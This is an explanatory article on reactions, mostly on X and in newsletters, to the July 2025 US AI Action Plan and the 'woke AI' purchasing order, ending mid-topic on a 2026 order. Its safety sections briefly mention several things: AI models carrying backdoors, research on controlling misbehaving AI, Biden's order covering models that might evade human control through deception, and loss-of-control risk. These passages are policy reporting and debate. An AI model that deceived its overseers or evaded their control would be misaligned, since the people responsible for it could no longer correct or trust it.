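# Reactions on X to the July 2025 US AI Action Plan and the "Woke AI" Order

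## What the White House published in July 2025, and who argued about it on X

*America's AI Action Plan* is a 28-page policy document that the White House released on 23 July 2025. It contains more than 90 recommendations to federal agencies, on subjects ranging from power lines to deepfake evidence in court. On the same day, President Trump signed three executive orders on AI. One of them, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", restricts which AI models federal agencies may buy. People argued about the plan and the orders on X (formerly Twitter), where several of the officials responsible for them also posted.

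### Where the plan came from

In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI. Among other things, it required developers of the most powerful models to report the results of their safety tests to the government. Trump rescinded it on the first day of his second term, 20 January 2025, and three days later signed a replacement, Executive Order 14179 (Federal Register, 2025). The new order required officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, and agencies to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of a new policy of American "global AI dominance". It also gave three presidential advisers 180 days to write an action plan. Its opening section contains the idea behind the "woke AI" order issued six months later, calling for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas".

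A week after the launch, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said that fear had driven nearly all of Biden's AI policy. He was speaking at a think-tank event transcribed in CSIS's *Unpacking the White House AI Action Plan with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios* (2025). He said his office had asked the public for ideas without expecting many people to notice, and received about 10,000 responses, from AI companies, financial firms, civil society groups and Hollywood stars.

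CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, called the early reaction largely positive and suggested this was because the plan included many ideas from the most prominent of those respondents. Some of the companies that praised the plan in July had suggested parts of it themselves.

Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio signed the plan. Sacks, a venture capitalist, was Trump's special advisor for AI and crypto. Rubio, the Secretary of State, signed in his second job as national security adviser. It is less clear who drafted the plan. Goldman (2025), in *Silicon Valley's elite descend on D.C. to celebrate Trump's AI Action Plan*, credited Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, a White House policy adviser and former investor at the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz. An earlier version of Wikipedia's *AI Action Plan* named Dean Ball, a policy writer then working in Kratsios's office, as the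 "primary staff drafter".

Ball made no such claim in *America's AI Action Plan*, his launch-day note in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. He named the three signatories as the authors and described months of research and writing, with agency comments that he thought had made the plan much stronger. But he wrote as one of the people who had done the work, and many of the congratulations went to him.

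### Three pillars and three orders

The plan has thirty headings, which its authors sorted into three "pillars".

The first pillar, on innovation, is the longest. It recommends setting up "regulatory sandboxes", in which regulators such as the Food and Drug Administration would let companies try out AI tools quickly if they agreed to share their data and results. It also contains much of what people later argued over, including a clause about federal money for states with burdensome AI laws and a call for research on how to understand and control AI systems.

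The second pillar covers infrastructure: data centers, chip factories and the electricity to run them. America's AI Action Plan recommends new exemptions from environmental review for data center work that normally has no significant effect on the environment. In the third pillar, on diplomacy and security, the plan recommends a Commerce Department program to gather proposals from groups of companies for "full-stack" exports, meaning chips, models and applications sold abroad as one package.

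Each pillar supplied the material for one of the orders that Trump signed that day:

- Under *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), in the Federal Register, agencies must speed up permits and offer federal land for large data centers and the equipment that powers them.
- Under *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), in the Federal Register, the Commerce Department had 90 days to set up the export program.
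- Under *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), in the Federal Register, agencies may buy only those large language models (systems trained on large amounts of text to produce text, such as ChatGPT) whose developers followed two "Unbiased AI Principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality.

Rubin, Damle and colleagues (2025) point out in *President Trump's AI Action Plan* that the plan is not formally binding, so no agency or company has to act on it. The orders, however, bind federal agencies. Ball described the plan as a catalogue of steps that agencies could take over the next one to three years with their existing money and legal powers. Most of it could therefore go ahead without Congress, but somebody in each agency still had to decide to act.

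Both the plan and the order cover government purchasing. The plan recommends, in one sentence, updating the guidelines so that the government contracts only with developers whose models are free of "top-down ideological bias". The order makes this an instruction to agency heads, who "shall" buy only models that meet the two principles. It gives the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that tells agencies how to carry this out, 120 days to issue guidance.

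An executive order is much weaker than a statute. It directs executive branch officials and affects private companies mainly through their dealings with those officials. It has to fit within existing law and the money Congress has provided. A later president can quickly cancel it, as Trump had just done with Biden's. All three July orders end with a standard clause saying they create no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court.

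People on both sides blurred the difference between a federal purchasing rule and a general ban. Sacks celebrated the "woke AI" order with the words "now it's law". The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), a short explainer, opens by describing the order as a prohibition on AI models that incorporate or promote concepts such as diversity, equity and inclusion, and only afterwards mentions federal purchasing. The Federal Register text contains no general ban, and it includes a line that the government "should be hesitant to regulate" models in the private marketplace.

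### A launch hosted by a podcast

Trump presented all this at "Winning the AI Race", an event at the Andrew Mellon Auditorium in Washington. The hosts were *All-In*, a technology and business podcast, and the Hill & Valley Forum, which TechRepublic's *Trump Exec Order Mandates No 'Woke' AI in Government* describes as a bipartisan organization that holds conferences on American innovation and competition with China. Sacks belonged to both the administration and *All-In*, where he is one of four hosts. Lai (2025) reported eight days before the event, in *Trump Set to Outline AI Priorities in Speech Asserting US Edge*, that Sacks and his cohosts were organizing it.

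According to Goldman, the hosts sat in front of American flags, went through the plan and interviewed guests. Vice President Vance, Kratsios and the heads of the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD took part. Jacob Helberg, one of the Hill & Valley founders on stage, was waiting to take up a senior post at the State Department. Trump then spoke for nearly an hour. A photograph in Axios' *Trump on AI* (2025) shows him at a lectern with the presidential seal, in front of the logos of the podcast and the forum. In Roll Call's transcript, *Donald Trump Delivers an AI Policy Speech and Signs Executive Orders* (2025), he thanks Sacks for organizing the summit and greets the other *All-In* hosts by name.

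The people who made the policy, the people who promoted it and much of its most enthusiastic audience already knew one another and were used to talking in public, so X suited them. Kratsios announced the plan in a short post that tagged the White House. Ball posted that he didn't quite know what to say and thanked people for their kind words. Christopher Rufo, a conservative activist best known for campaigning against diversity programs, tagged Sacks, Krishnan and Ball to congratulate them and mentioned that he had given some advice on how to define "woke AI." Sacks publicly credited him for it. Anyone with an account could publicly praise or attack the drafters and had some chance of an answer, whereas with most federal policy documents they would have to write to an agency.

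### The camps

The officials' most natural allies in the argument were accelerationists, who believe people should develop AI as fast as possible. On X the movement is called "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, and its best-known account is Beff Jezos. Investors and technology executives often wanted the same policies from Washington, mostly for commercial reasons.

The AI safety community consists of researchers, advocates and writers who work on preventing severe harm from advanced AI. Its members disagree with the accelerationists on many questions, but the two groups were closer than usual on the plan. Zvi Mowshowitz, a newsletter writer in the safety camp, sorts people into "the worried" and "the unworried", and he found both pleasantly surprised. In *America's AI Action Plan Is Pretty Good*, he notes that Beff Jezos told Ball he had dropped his crown (an internet compliment), while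 Anthropic, an AI company that often warns of catastrophic risks, said it was encouraged by the plan.

Some of the hostility came from Trump's own side. The populist right shares his dislike of diversity programs and the Biden administration, but distrusts the technology industry and much of what it wants to build. Joe Allen, who writes about technology for Steve Bannon's *War Room*, is the clearest example. Rufo, also on the right, was delighted, but his interest was in the "woke AI" order, which a person could support without caring how many data centers the country builds.

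Democrats, civil rights advocates and consumer groups were the main opposition from the left. They objected to the "woke AI" order and to the lack of federal rules for AI companies. Few of their surviving statements were first posted on X. Congressional Democrats issued a formal statement the day after the launch, and the Congressional Black Caucus Foundation published an explainer. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy organization, called the plan "a corporate giveaway" in a comment that Good Morning America (2025) reported.

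### What survives of the argument

Only an incomplete record of the July 2025 argument on X remains, made up of saved threads and posts that newsletter writers copied or reporters quoted. Part of the debate also took place outside X, in newsletters, in interviews and on LessWrong, a discussion forum popular with the AI safety community.

The most useful single collection is Zvi's. He goes through the plan item by item, comments on nearly everything in it, and then reproduces or summarizes what other people wrote. For most posts he prints a name, a colon and the text, without naming the platform. Handles such as @DavidSacks suggest that a post came from X but don't prove it. He reduces long threads, including those by the safety writers Steven Adler and Daniel Eth, to a sentence or two of paraphrase. He is also a participant in the debate, and his title shows his verdict. A writer with different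 friends and views would presumably have saved different posts.

The day after the launch, the White House published its own collection of reactions in a press release titled *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025). It contains more than fifty endorsements, including ones from xAI, Meta, the National Mining Association and a lobby for soft-drink makers. It mixes social media posts with press statements without labeling which are which, and it includes no critics.

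Even the friendly entries in the White House press release need to be read with care. In its excerpt, Anthropic speaks warmly of the plan and asks for attention to catastrophic risks and for strong export controls (limits on selling advanced chips abroad). The excerpt isn't false, but it leaves out a request for transparency standards that Zvi includes in his summary of the company's response.

Zvi and the White House press office each chose posts that suited their purposes, and neither recorded how many people had seen or liked a post. Their collections are good evidence that named people held certain views and of how they worded them, but not of how common those views were on X. Measuring that would require sampling posts by a fixed rule and counting how many expressed each view. For instance, there are few posts by Democrats, which may be because Democrats had less to say on X that week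 or only because Zvi follows few of them.

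## Praise from accelerationists, and the objection from the populist right

Three days after the launch, David Sacks posted a thread on X about what he called "a historic week for AI policy". It runs to ten posts and is the fullest surviving version of the supporters' case on the platform. Sacks (2025) used his personal account, which carries the label "Personal views only", although he was describing policy he had helped to make. After an introduction he made eight numbered points:

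1. Trump had declared an AI race much as President Kennedy declared the space race, and the outcome would determine the superpowers of the 21st century.
2. America would win by out-innovating its competitors. Sacks quoted Trump's call for "one common sense federal standard that supersedes all states". He added that training a model on copyrighted work doesn't violate copyright law, though a model may not plagiarize in what it produces.
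3. AI needs data centers, chip factories and a great deal of electricity. Sacks cited $92 billion of investments that Trump had announced in Pittsburgh on 15 July, and Trump's promise of blue-collar jobs.
4. The world should run on American technology and not on China's. Trump blamed Biden's export restrictions for driving friendly countries toward Chinese suppliers.
5. Victory would be hollow if American models enforced an ideology of their own, hence the "woke AI" order.
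6. Technology companies should put American workers first. Sacks reported some "hard talk" from Trump for an industry that had moved jobs abroad.
7. The government would guard against misuse and theft of AI while regulating lightly. Trump treated the dangers as a reason to build the technology first.
8. The most striking thing about the speech was its optimism about America.

Most of the quotations come from Trump's speech. This matters most for the second point, because the speech went further than the plan on state laws.

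The space-race comparison also appears in the plan's introduction. It conveys the rivalry well enough, but Kennedy set a specific goal, a Moon landing within the decade, and the government paid for it. The plan sets no comparable goal and leaves most of the building to private companies. Sacks came closest to defining victory in his fourth point, where winning means that other countries use American technology. Some people worried about AI risk thought the race itself was the danger.

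### Shorter tributes

Kratsios's launch-day post summarized the program in three capitalized verbs, "out-innovate", "build" and "export", one for each pillar. Juan Londono, another supporter, found it "refreshing to see the admin step away from the pessimism" of recent AI policy, in a comment Zvi reproduces. He liked the focus on getting AI right "instead of how not to get it wrong". Beff Jezos praised Dean Ball without saying which policies he liked.

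xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which then owned X, was more specific. In a statement that the White House included in its press release, the company welcomed "a positive step toward removing regulatory barriers and enabling even faster innovation".

Other organizations in that release tended to praise whatever was closest to their own business. Meta's Joel Kaplan praised the regulatory environment for a company investing hundreds of billions of dollars in American infrastructure. The National Mining Association welcomed the news about coal plants. The Oil and Gas Workers Association wrote "Demand = Drilling" and added that drilling equals jobs. I don't doubt that they meant it, but such endorsements are weak evidence of whether the whole strategy would work.

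The position of Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, is less clear. *Trump's surprisingly OK AI Action Plan*, an issue of the newsletter Transformer published that week, named him as someone who could "get behind" the plan alongside AI safety groups. That is a journalist's description, and the White House release has no entry for Andreessen or his firm.

The firm's own position is clearer. In its recommendations for the plan, a16z had asked for policies that would help startups, which it calls "Little Tech", compete. Three weeks after the launch, it released a podcast, *The State of American AI Policy*, in which Casado, Midha and Torenberg (2025) discussed the change from "pause AI" to "win the AI race". In its summary, the firm credits the plan with putting open source at the center. Andreessen later joined Sacks on another a16z podcast, which the firm advertised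 as explaining why open source is "America's secret weapon".

### The argument about China

Supporters reasoned that because private companies do most of the innovating, the country that lets them move fastest should lead. R Street, a free-market think tank, summed up the argument in the title of its piece, *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China*. At the launch event, Vance warned that "if we regulate ourselves to death we should blame our own leaders" (Fortune, 2025).

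Evans (2025), a technology analyst, wrote in his newsletter that Biden's officials believed Washington had "missed" social media and were determined to control AI early. He thought this made them hostile to startups and open source, which by default left AI to the largest companies. By this argument, deregulation should increase competition, though several of the largest companies were also delighted with the plan.

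Open-weight models were the second part of the strategy. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers learned in training, so that anyone can download, run and modify the models. Startups can then build on a model without depending on its developer, and businesses can keep sensitive data on their own machines. American open-weight models could become a global standard if enough researchers and companies abroad adopted them, which is why the plan attributes "geostrategic value" to them.

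Semafor's *Trump's AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) described the plan's support for open models as unexpected, since some officials worried that China was benefiting from shared American knowledge. Chinese researchers had reportedly built military applications on Meta's Llama. *Trump's AI Action Plan*, a generally friendly review in the newsletter ChinaTalk, welcomed the support but doubted that encouragement would be enough without serious public money or companies that saw a business case for releasing their best work. Zvi argued that because anyone can alter an open model after its release, its developer can't guarantee that it will keep the "American values" the plan wants it to have.

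The case for energy was that more power would allow more data centers, and exports would get the resulting technology to allies before Chinese companies could supply them. In its summary of the plan, the White House contrasts an American power supply that has stagnated since the 1970s with China's rapidly growing grid.

Pethokoukis (2025), who addresses his readers as fellow "pro-growth" people, credited the plan with being honest about its aim of geostrategic competitiveness, but titled his piece *Trump's New AI Plan Is Necessary but Insufficient*.

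### Policies that pulled the other way

Several readers who liked the plan pointed out that the administration was restricting things the strategy needed, most obviously skilled people. According to Just Security's *Assessing the Trump Administration's AI Action Plan*, about half of the PhD-level AI researchers in the United States were born abroad, and immigrants founded almost two-thirds of the top AI startups. The plan contains nothing on immigration, and the administration was making it harder for skilled immigrants to enter. Just Security found the omission politically unsurprising because skilled immigration divides the technologists from Trump's base.

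The plan also calls for investment in new kinds of AI research, and Zvi asked how this fitted with the "giant cuts" to academic and scientific funding elsewhere. Just Security made the same objection, but thought the Pentagon's research agency and the national laboratories might still be able to pay for useful work.

Zvi noticed that the plan embraces new energy sources such as geothermal, nuclear fission and fusion, but leaves out wind and solar. The permitting order, as published in the Federal Register, similarly covers equipment for gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal power, along with other "dispatchable baseload" sources, meaning steady ones that operators can call on when needed. Data centers run all night, which is a reason to prefer these sources, but solar farms with batteries can also supply power after dark, and a government truly short of electricity would presumably want them.

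The export strategy had its own difficulty. It depends on allies trusting American suppliers, and Just Security warned that tariffs on those same allies could undermine that trust. ChinaTalk wrote that the plan seemed to come from "a parallel universe" in which the White House had not also produced DOGE, its campaign of cuts to the federal government, and a chaotic trade policy. (Sales of advanced chips to China raised a related complaint.)

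Zvi excused the drafters because they had no power over immigration or solar policy. That seems fair to them, but it doesn't fix the argument, because whether America outcompetes China depends on what the whole government does.

### Greene and Allen

Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican congresswoman from Georgia and usually a firm ally of Trump, objected on X on 24 July. The Daily Beast's *MTG Splits With Trump Due to 'Deep Concerns' Over AI Plan* quotes her post at length. She acknowledged the "many promised benefits of AI", but complained that the president's order demanded rapid expansion "with little to no guardrails and breaks". She also thought it threatened to withhold federal money from states that regulate AI, which she called "an absolute threat to federalism".

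Greene didn't dispute that America was competing with China, but "Competing with China does not mean become like China", she wrote, in a passage that Baio's *MTG again lashes out at Trump this time over his AI plan* also quotes. For Greene, becoming like China meant overriding the states, replacing workers on a scale that would create "mass poverty", and damaging the environment and water supply.

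Greene and the launch's hosts disagreed sharply about jobs. David Friedberg, one of the *All-In* hosts, said on stage that AI was "not destroying jobs", according to Fortune. The plan is more cautious, and recommends money for retraining people who lose their jobs to AI and a research hub to study the effects on workers.

Greene's longest complaint was about water. She called data centers "black holes" that use "literally millions of gallons per day" for cooling, and predicted lawsuits between counties. The Daily Beast cites a Federation of American Scientists memo with a lower figure, hundreds of thousands of gallons a day for a single very large AI data center, so her number may be too high for many sites. But her concern has some basis in the order, which directs officials to ease permitting under the Clean Water Act, among other laws, and contains no provision on how much water data centers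 may use.

Joe Allen, of Steve Bannon's *War Room*, objected to a metaphor in Trump's speech. Trump had called the AI industry "a beautiful baby that's born" and said that "we have to grow that baby and let that baby thrive". Sacks quoted the line approvingly in his thread. Allen, in a comment that Zvi reproduces, placed the image "somewhere between Terminator and The Omen", films about killer machines and a child Antichrist.

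Two people can't show how much of the populist right agreed, but recent votes and statements in Congress were some evidence that Republicans disliked taking AI law away from the states. In May, Greene had voted for the House version of Trump's tax and spending bill, which included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. She later said she would have voted no had she known about the moratorium. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

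### Where the funding threat is

Greene attributed the threat to an executive order, which *Marjorie Taylor Greene blasts Trump over AI environmental impacts* (Willson, 2025) identifies as the one on data center permitting. That order has no clause about state AI laws or money for states that pass them. The threat is in the action plan, as Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Action Plan Proposes Defunding States With Regulations* (2025) had reported the day before her post. Greene was right that the administration had made the threat, but in July it was still a recommendation.

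According to the plain-text copy in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the federal government should not allow AI-related funding to go "toward states with burdensome AI regulations that waste these funds". But the plan adds that Washington should leave states free to pass "prudent" laws, as long as these don't hold back innovation too much.

The plan recommends that OMB work with agencies that have discretion over AI-related funding. Those agencies would consider each state's "AI regulatory climate" and limit funding where a state's rules "may hinder the effectiveness" of the money. The plan also recommends that the Federal Communications Commission examine whether state AI rules interfere with the commission's work.

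The plan's funding clause is narrower than the moratorium, which would have stopped states from regulating whether or not they took federal money. How much narrower depends on the meaning of "burdensome" and "prudent", which the plan doesn't define. Zvi was comfortable with the clause if officials aimed it at laws on algorithmic discrimination, but worried they might treat any cost to a developer as a burden. In the White House release, Alliance for the Future, an advocacy group, presented the clause as an incentive, saying that states with "clear, effective AI policies" would be better placed for federal support.

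Supporters of a single federal standard argued on practical grounds that a company usually offers the same model across the country, so it could face fifty sets of rules, and the strictest large state can end up setting policy for everyone. Big companies can hire lawyers to deal with this more easily than startups can. The US Chamber of Commerce complained in the release of "conflicting state-level laws", and the James Madison Institute, a think tank, wanted lawmakers to root out AI regulation "even in red states".

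The argument for overriding state AI laws would have been much stronger if Congress had offered a serious federal standard at the same time. Zvi observed that people who call for one federal rule in place of fifty state rules often want that rule to permit everything. Congressional Democrats said that states were acting because there was no "meaningful federal alternative".

### Executive Order 14365 and after

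Republicans in Congress tried again in November 2025 to block state enforcement of AI laws, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. On 11 December Trump signed Executive Order 14365, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence". It directs federal officials to challenge certain state AI laws and provides for limits on funding to states whose rules conflict with federal policy. Greene had been mistaken in July when she described an executive order as threatening state funding, but this order did threaten it.

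Many headlines reported that Trump had blocked state AI laws. Techdirt's *Trump Pretends To Block State AI Laws; Media Pretends That's Legal* (2025) objected that an executive order can't do that. Six months later, Levy's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging ahead* (2026) reported that states were increasingly regulating AI while Congress stalled. Their new bills were narrower than earlier attempts and covered issues such as children's use of chatbots, employers' use of AI and the prevention of catastrophes.

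In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, offered a compromise. Their draft would preempt state AI laws for three years and write existing federal AI programs into law (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

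Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by September, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). Addicting Info's explainer *Who gets to regulate AI?* reports that in late October there was still no comprehensive federal AI law, and Colorado's law was being fought over in court. At the end of November, the privacy group EPIC was still contesting federal attempts to override the states, arguing that neither a president nor an agency can erase a state's law (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

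## How people worried about AI risk judged the plan

Most people in the AI safety community had expected something much worse. Transformer had braced for a plan that wouldn't "even pay lip service" to the risks, and reported that almost everyone it spoke to that week was pleasantly surprised. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, told Transformer the plan was "cautiously promising". Brendan Steinhauser, of the Alliance for Secure AI, was "pretty happy" with much of it. Both made these comments in interviews, not on X.

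### What the plan kept or added

Much of the relief concerned a small office in the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which began under Biden as the AI Safety Institute. The plan gave CAISI the lead role in working with developers to test the most capable American models for national security risks, including cyberattacks and help with making chemical, biological or nuclear weapons (White House, 2025). CAISI would also check models from adversary countries for backdoors and other malicious behavior. In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, published on launch day, Charlie Bullock (2025) of the legal think tank LawAI put this section first among the parts that excited him.

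The plan has several other recommendations that safety advocates had wanted:

- DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would lead a program on interpretability (working out why a model produced a given output), control (keeping an AI system in check even if it misbehaves) and robustness (resisting inputs that someone has designed to make it fail).
- Institutions that receive federal research money would have to use DNA synthesis companies that screen the sequences people order and verify their customers. The government would enforce this instead of taking the institutions' word for it.
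- Officials would explore using location features on advanced chips to check that the chips weren't in "countries of concern". They would also write new export controls on the components of chip-making machines.
- Federal cybersecurity playbooks would cover AI systems, and agencies' security officers would consult CAISI when responding to incidents.

The DNA screening clause is the closest of these to a firm rule because it calls for a requirement and ways to enforce it, though the plan leaves officials to work out what those would be. The plan also asks synthesis companies to share data about suspicious customers. Otherwise, a person could order pieces of a dangerous sequence from several companies, none of which would see the whole. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, a shared database would help close this gap, but Congress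 would probably have to fund it.

The plan justifies the research on interpretability and control mainly on practical grounds. Developers often can't explain a model's output, which makes the model hard to trust in defense or anywhere else "where lives are at stake". Zvi liked this reasoning and argued that nobody can deploy a system they can't rely on, so even someone who cares only about beating China should want far more spending on safety research.

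### What it left out

The plan never mentions artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, or the superintelligence that might follow it. It also doesn't discuss human extinction or loss of control, when people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Michael Kleinman of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on these dangers, told Transformer that the plan was a "missed opportunity" to talk about loss of control. Pethokoukis liked the plan's focus on growth, but the omission bothered him too. He put the chance of machines acting against their creators' wishes at "likely not zero" and thought the government should talk about it.

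Zvi thought the drafters were preparing for AGI as best they could without admitting it. He may be right, but this is a guess about their motives, and an official who reads only the plan could not confirm it.

The plan leaves a more practical gap by not requiring companies to test their models or let CAISI test them. Transformer pointed out that better evaluation methods are only useful if companies use them. Zvi asked how officials would make sure they could test models before release, and what they would do if they found something alarming.

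Biden's 2023 order went further here, with the testing and reporting requirements mentioned in Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security* (2026). It also named the danger that Trump's plan avoids naming, by including models that might evade human control through deception in its definition of covered models. But it gave officials no power to block a release, and it lasted less than fifteen months. CAISI's testing also began under Biden, so the plan mostly preserved existing work in that area. The plan's advantage was that it came from a Republican White House, which made it harder for a later Republican official to dismiss the work as Biden's.

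### The threads, and Anthropic's reply

Zvi summarized the responses of four safety writers in a sentence or two each. He described two of the responses as threads and didn't say where the other two appeared.

In a thread, Daniel Eth listed good things in the plan and remarked on how positive the reactions were, but he was disappointed that the plan didn't mention AGI. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, emphasized how much competent work had gone into the plan and picked out its most useful proposals. His concerns were similar to Zvi's.

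Peter Wildeford, a forecaster and policy researcher, began by noting that Trump and Rubio were now officially describing AI as a new industrial revolution. He was also glad that the critical statement from congressional Democrats mentioned AGI, though only once. The plan did not mention AGI at all.

Harlan Stewart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was the least satisfied. He granted that the plan had "some good stuff", in Zvi's paraphrase, but didn't think it was a serious response to what Sacks himself had once called a "potential successor species". He contrasted it with the Manhattan Project, the Montreal Protocol (the treaty that protects the ozone layer) and Operation Warp Speed, Trump's program to speed up Covid vaccines. In each case, governments had treated a problem as urgent and acted on a matching scale. Zvi conceded the point, but added that people do the best they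 can under the circumstances.

Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* called the emphasis on misuse and future risks "appropriate and excellent" and urged the government to keep investing in CAISI, partly because AI models were getting better at tasks relevant to biological weapons. Its main request was a national rule requiring leading developers to report publicly on their safety testing. Anthropic already published such information voluntarily, so the rule would have required less change from it than from some of its competitors.

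### Zvi and Habryka

Zvi found it hard to imagine this administration approving a much better plan. He also thought that people worried about AI risk and people who weren't mostly agreed on what to do next, since both wanted more electricity, strong export controls and a government that understood AI. In his view, accelerationists could enjoy the plan's defiant tone while people like him got sensible actions.

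Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, answered him in the comments there. He called the plan "close to the worst piece of policy work" he had seen. He agreed that the people who wrote it were competent, but said they were competently organizing a race toward systems that he thought had a substantial chance of killing everyone. He compared himself to a researcher on nuclear war whose colleagues applaud a plan to triple the country's arsenal because it also includes some iodine supplements against fallout.

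Zvi wanted to separate the plan's rhetoric from its substance. Habryka replied that in a document like this "the rhetoric is the central substance". The plan has no legal force and many of its recommendations are vague, so officials have to decide what they mean. Habryka thought they would take their direction from the opening paragraphs, which say that winning the race "will usher in a new golden age of human flourishing". He expected them to drop clauses that hindered the race and add ones that helped it.

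Both writers had gone through the plan heading by heading, and their verdicts on four subjects show where they differed:

| Provision | Zvi | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| Chip manufacturing in America | Shares the goal and wanted "a much bigger push" | "Basically the worst", because control over scarce chips is the best hope for later coordination |
| Evaluations | "Good stuff" on the general science of testing; "excellent" on national security tests | Bad on the general science, since better measurements help developers improve models faster; "maybe good" on national security tests |
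| Interpretability, control and robustness | "Pleasantly surprised to see this here at all" | "Kind of good", mostly for the research on control |
| Biosecurity | Very helpful, though far from sufficient, against the biggest near-term danger | "Mostly irrelevant", but could be good |

People worried about AI risk agreed most about interpretability and disagreed most about chips. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, so governments that agreed to slow AI down could do it by controlling the supply. Habryka wanted to preserve that bottleneck, while Zvi wanted more of the factories in America, where they could shift the strategic balance toward the US. People who expect the race to continue whatever Washington does will probably side with Zvi, while those who think governments could still stop it have good reason to side with Habryka.

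Zvi replied that the plan was nowhere near the "full economic mobilization" Habryka had described, and that the prospects for a treaty were no worse than they had been a week earlier. Habryka disagreed, saying he knew of no earlier document with as much official backing that had framed AI so explicitly as a race. He would have preferred one that mostly ignored the subject, or something like Biden's order, even with "15 muddled priorities". He also objected to the word "good", saying that if Zvi meant the plan was less destructive than anything else these officials might have written, he should have said that.

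Habryka was right about the word. Readers who saw only Zvi's title would have taken away a much warmer verdict than his argument supports. But his claim that the plan had almost no force beyond its rhetoric was too strong. Transformer reported two days after the launch that Senator Tom Cotton was already using the line about chip location to support his Chip Security Act. One clause had given a senator something to cite. (The same issue reported that a House committee was looking to soften the bill.)

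In a second post the following week, Zvi still thought the individual proposals were about as good as anyone could have hoped for, but he now called the rhetoric "alarmingly (but unsurprisingly) terrible". He worried that officials would take praise for the proposals as praise for the whole approach. His view on treaties had also changed. He wrote that the proposals did nothing to make international cooperation harder, but that the rhetoric was "a completely different story". He credited the drafters with doing as well as they plausibly could, given that people like Sacks could veto their work.

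Some readers on LessWrong thought he had conceded too much. One told him that plenty of people already commented on Trump's rhetoric, and that he was more useful when he explained what agencies should do. In another reply to Habryka, a commenter argued that accelerationists had spent heavily on relationships with the people now in power, while the safety camp had backed Biden and was left with "approximately no political capital". The commenter therefore considered any concession a fantastic result. The commenter also expected the government to carry out most of the plan badly, including the parts Habryka feared, and suggested that safety people help with the parts they liked.

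This is a reasonable account of how the safety clauses got into the plan, but it doesn't answer Habryka's objection, because a group can win real concessions and still be wrong to praise the policy that contains them.

### Chip sales to China

Shortly before the launch, the administration had decided to let Nvidia resume selling its H20 chip to China. Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with earlier American limits, so it was much less powerful than the company's best chips. The plan nevertheless calls denying adversaries access to advanced computing "a matter of both geostrategic competition and national security".

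Anthropic quoted that line back to the White House and asked it to keep export controls on the H20. It argued that the Chinese manufacturer Huawei made chips with more raw computing power but couldn't make enough of them, and that no Chinese chip matched the H20's memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip moves data in and out of memory. Bandwidth limits how much computing a model can do while it works on a user's request, and newer "reasoning" models improve when they do more of this computing. Anthropic therefore expected the H20 to help China where its own chips were weakest.

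Twenty national security experts signed a letter urging the administration to restrict the sales. In late July, press reports citing two unnamed sources said that Nvidia had ordered 300,000 more H20s from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes its chips. This particularly annoyed Zvi because TSMC's capacity is limited, so every chip it makes for China takes the place of one it might have made for an American customer.

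According to Wildeford's summary, Kratsios said at the think-tank event a week after the launch that the rules were fine and the government mainly lacked the resources to enforce them. He said it would keep strict controls on the most advanced chips and license sales of less advanced ones. By that standard, H20 sales didn't contradict the plan, since the plan doesn't specify which chips are too advanced to sell.

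The episode gives Habryka's reading some support. A general promise to spread American technology around the world proved easier to act on than one to deny it to adversaries, and the plan's wording allowed for both. But the White House made the decision before it published the plan, so the plan's rhetoric can't have caused it. Export controls were also an odd test case for Habryka, who thought they had badly damaged diplomacy with China and were only "probably good" overall.

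### CAISI's work since July 2025

Kratsios's remarks about CAISI at the same event were less encouraging. According to Wildeford, he said its new job was the hard science of measurement rather than vague notions of "safety". Zvi thought the measurement work was worth doing but feared that officials would ignore any danger they couldn't yet measure.

CAISI did keep testing models. By June 2026 it had voluntary agreements with major developers to evaluate their models before release, focusing on cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* (2026), a note from the law firm Taft, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft among the companies that had submitted models. IFP, a think tank that wants the government to prepare better for advanced AI, calls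 CAISI the government's main hub for tracking the technology.

So officials hadn't dropped this clause, as Habryka might have expected. The answer to Zvi's question about testing before release was partly reassuring, since officials could do it when a company agreed. Davis Wright Tremaine didn't include loss of control in its list of risks.

### The June 2026 order

In spring 2026 Anthropic held back the public release of Claude Mythos, a model that had reportedly found thousands of serious security flaws in widely used software. Anthropic worked with affected companies to fix the flaws first. The White House then drafted an executive order on frontier models, which Trump was due to sign on 21 May.

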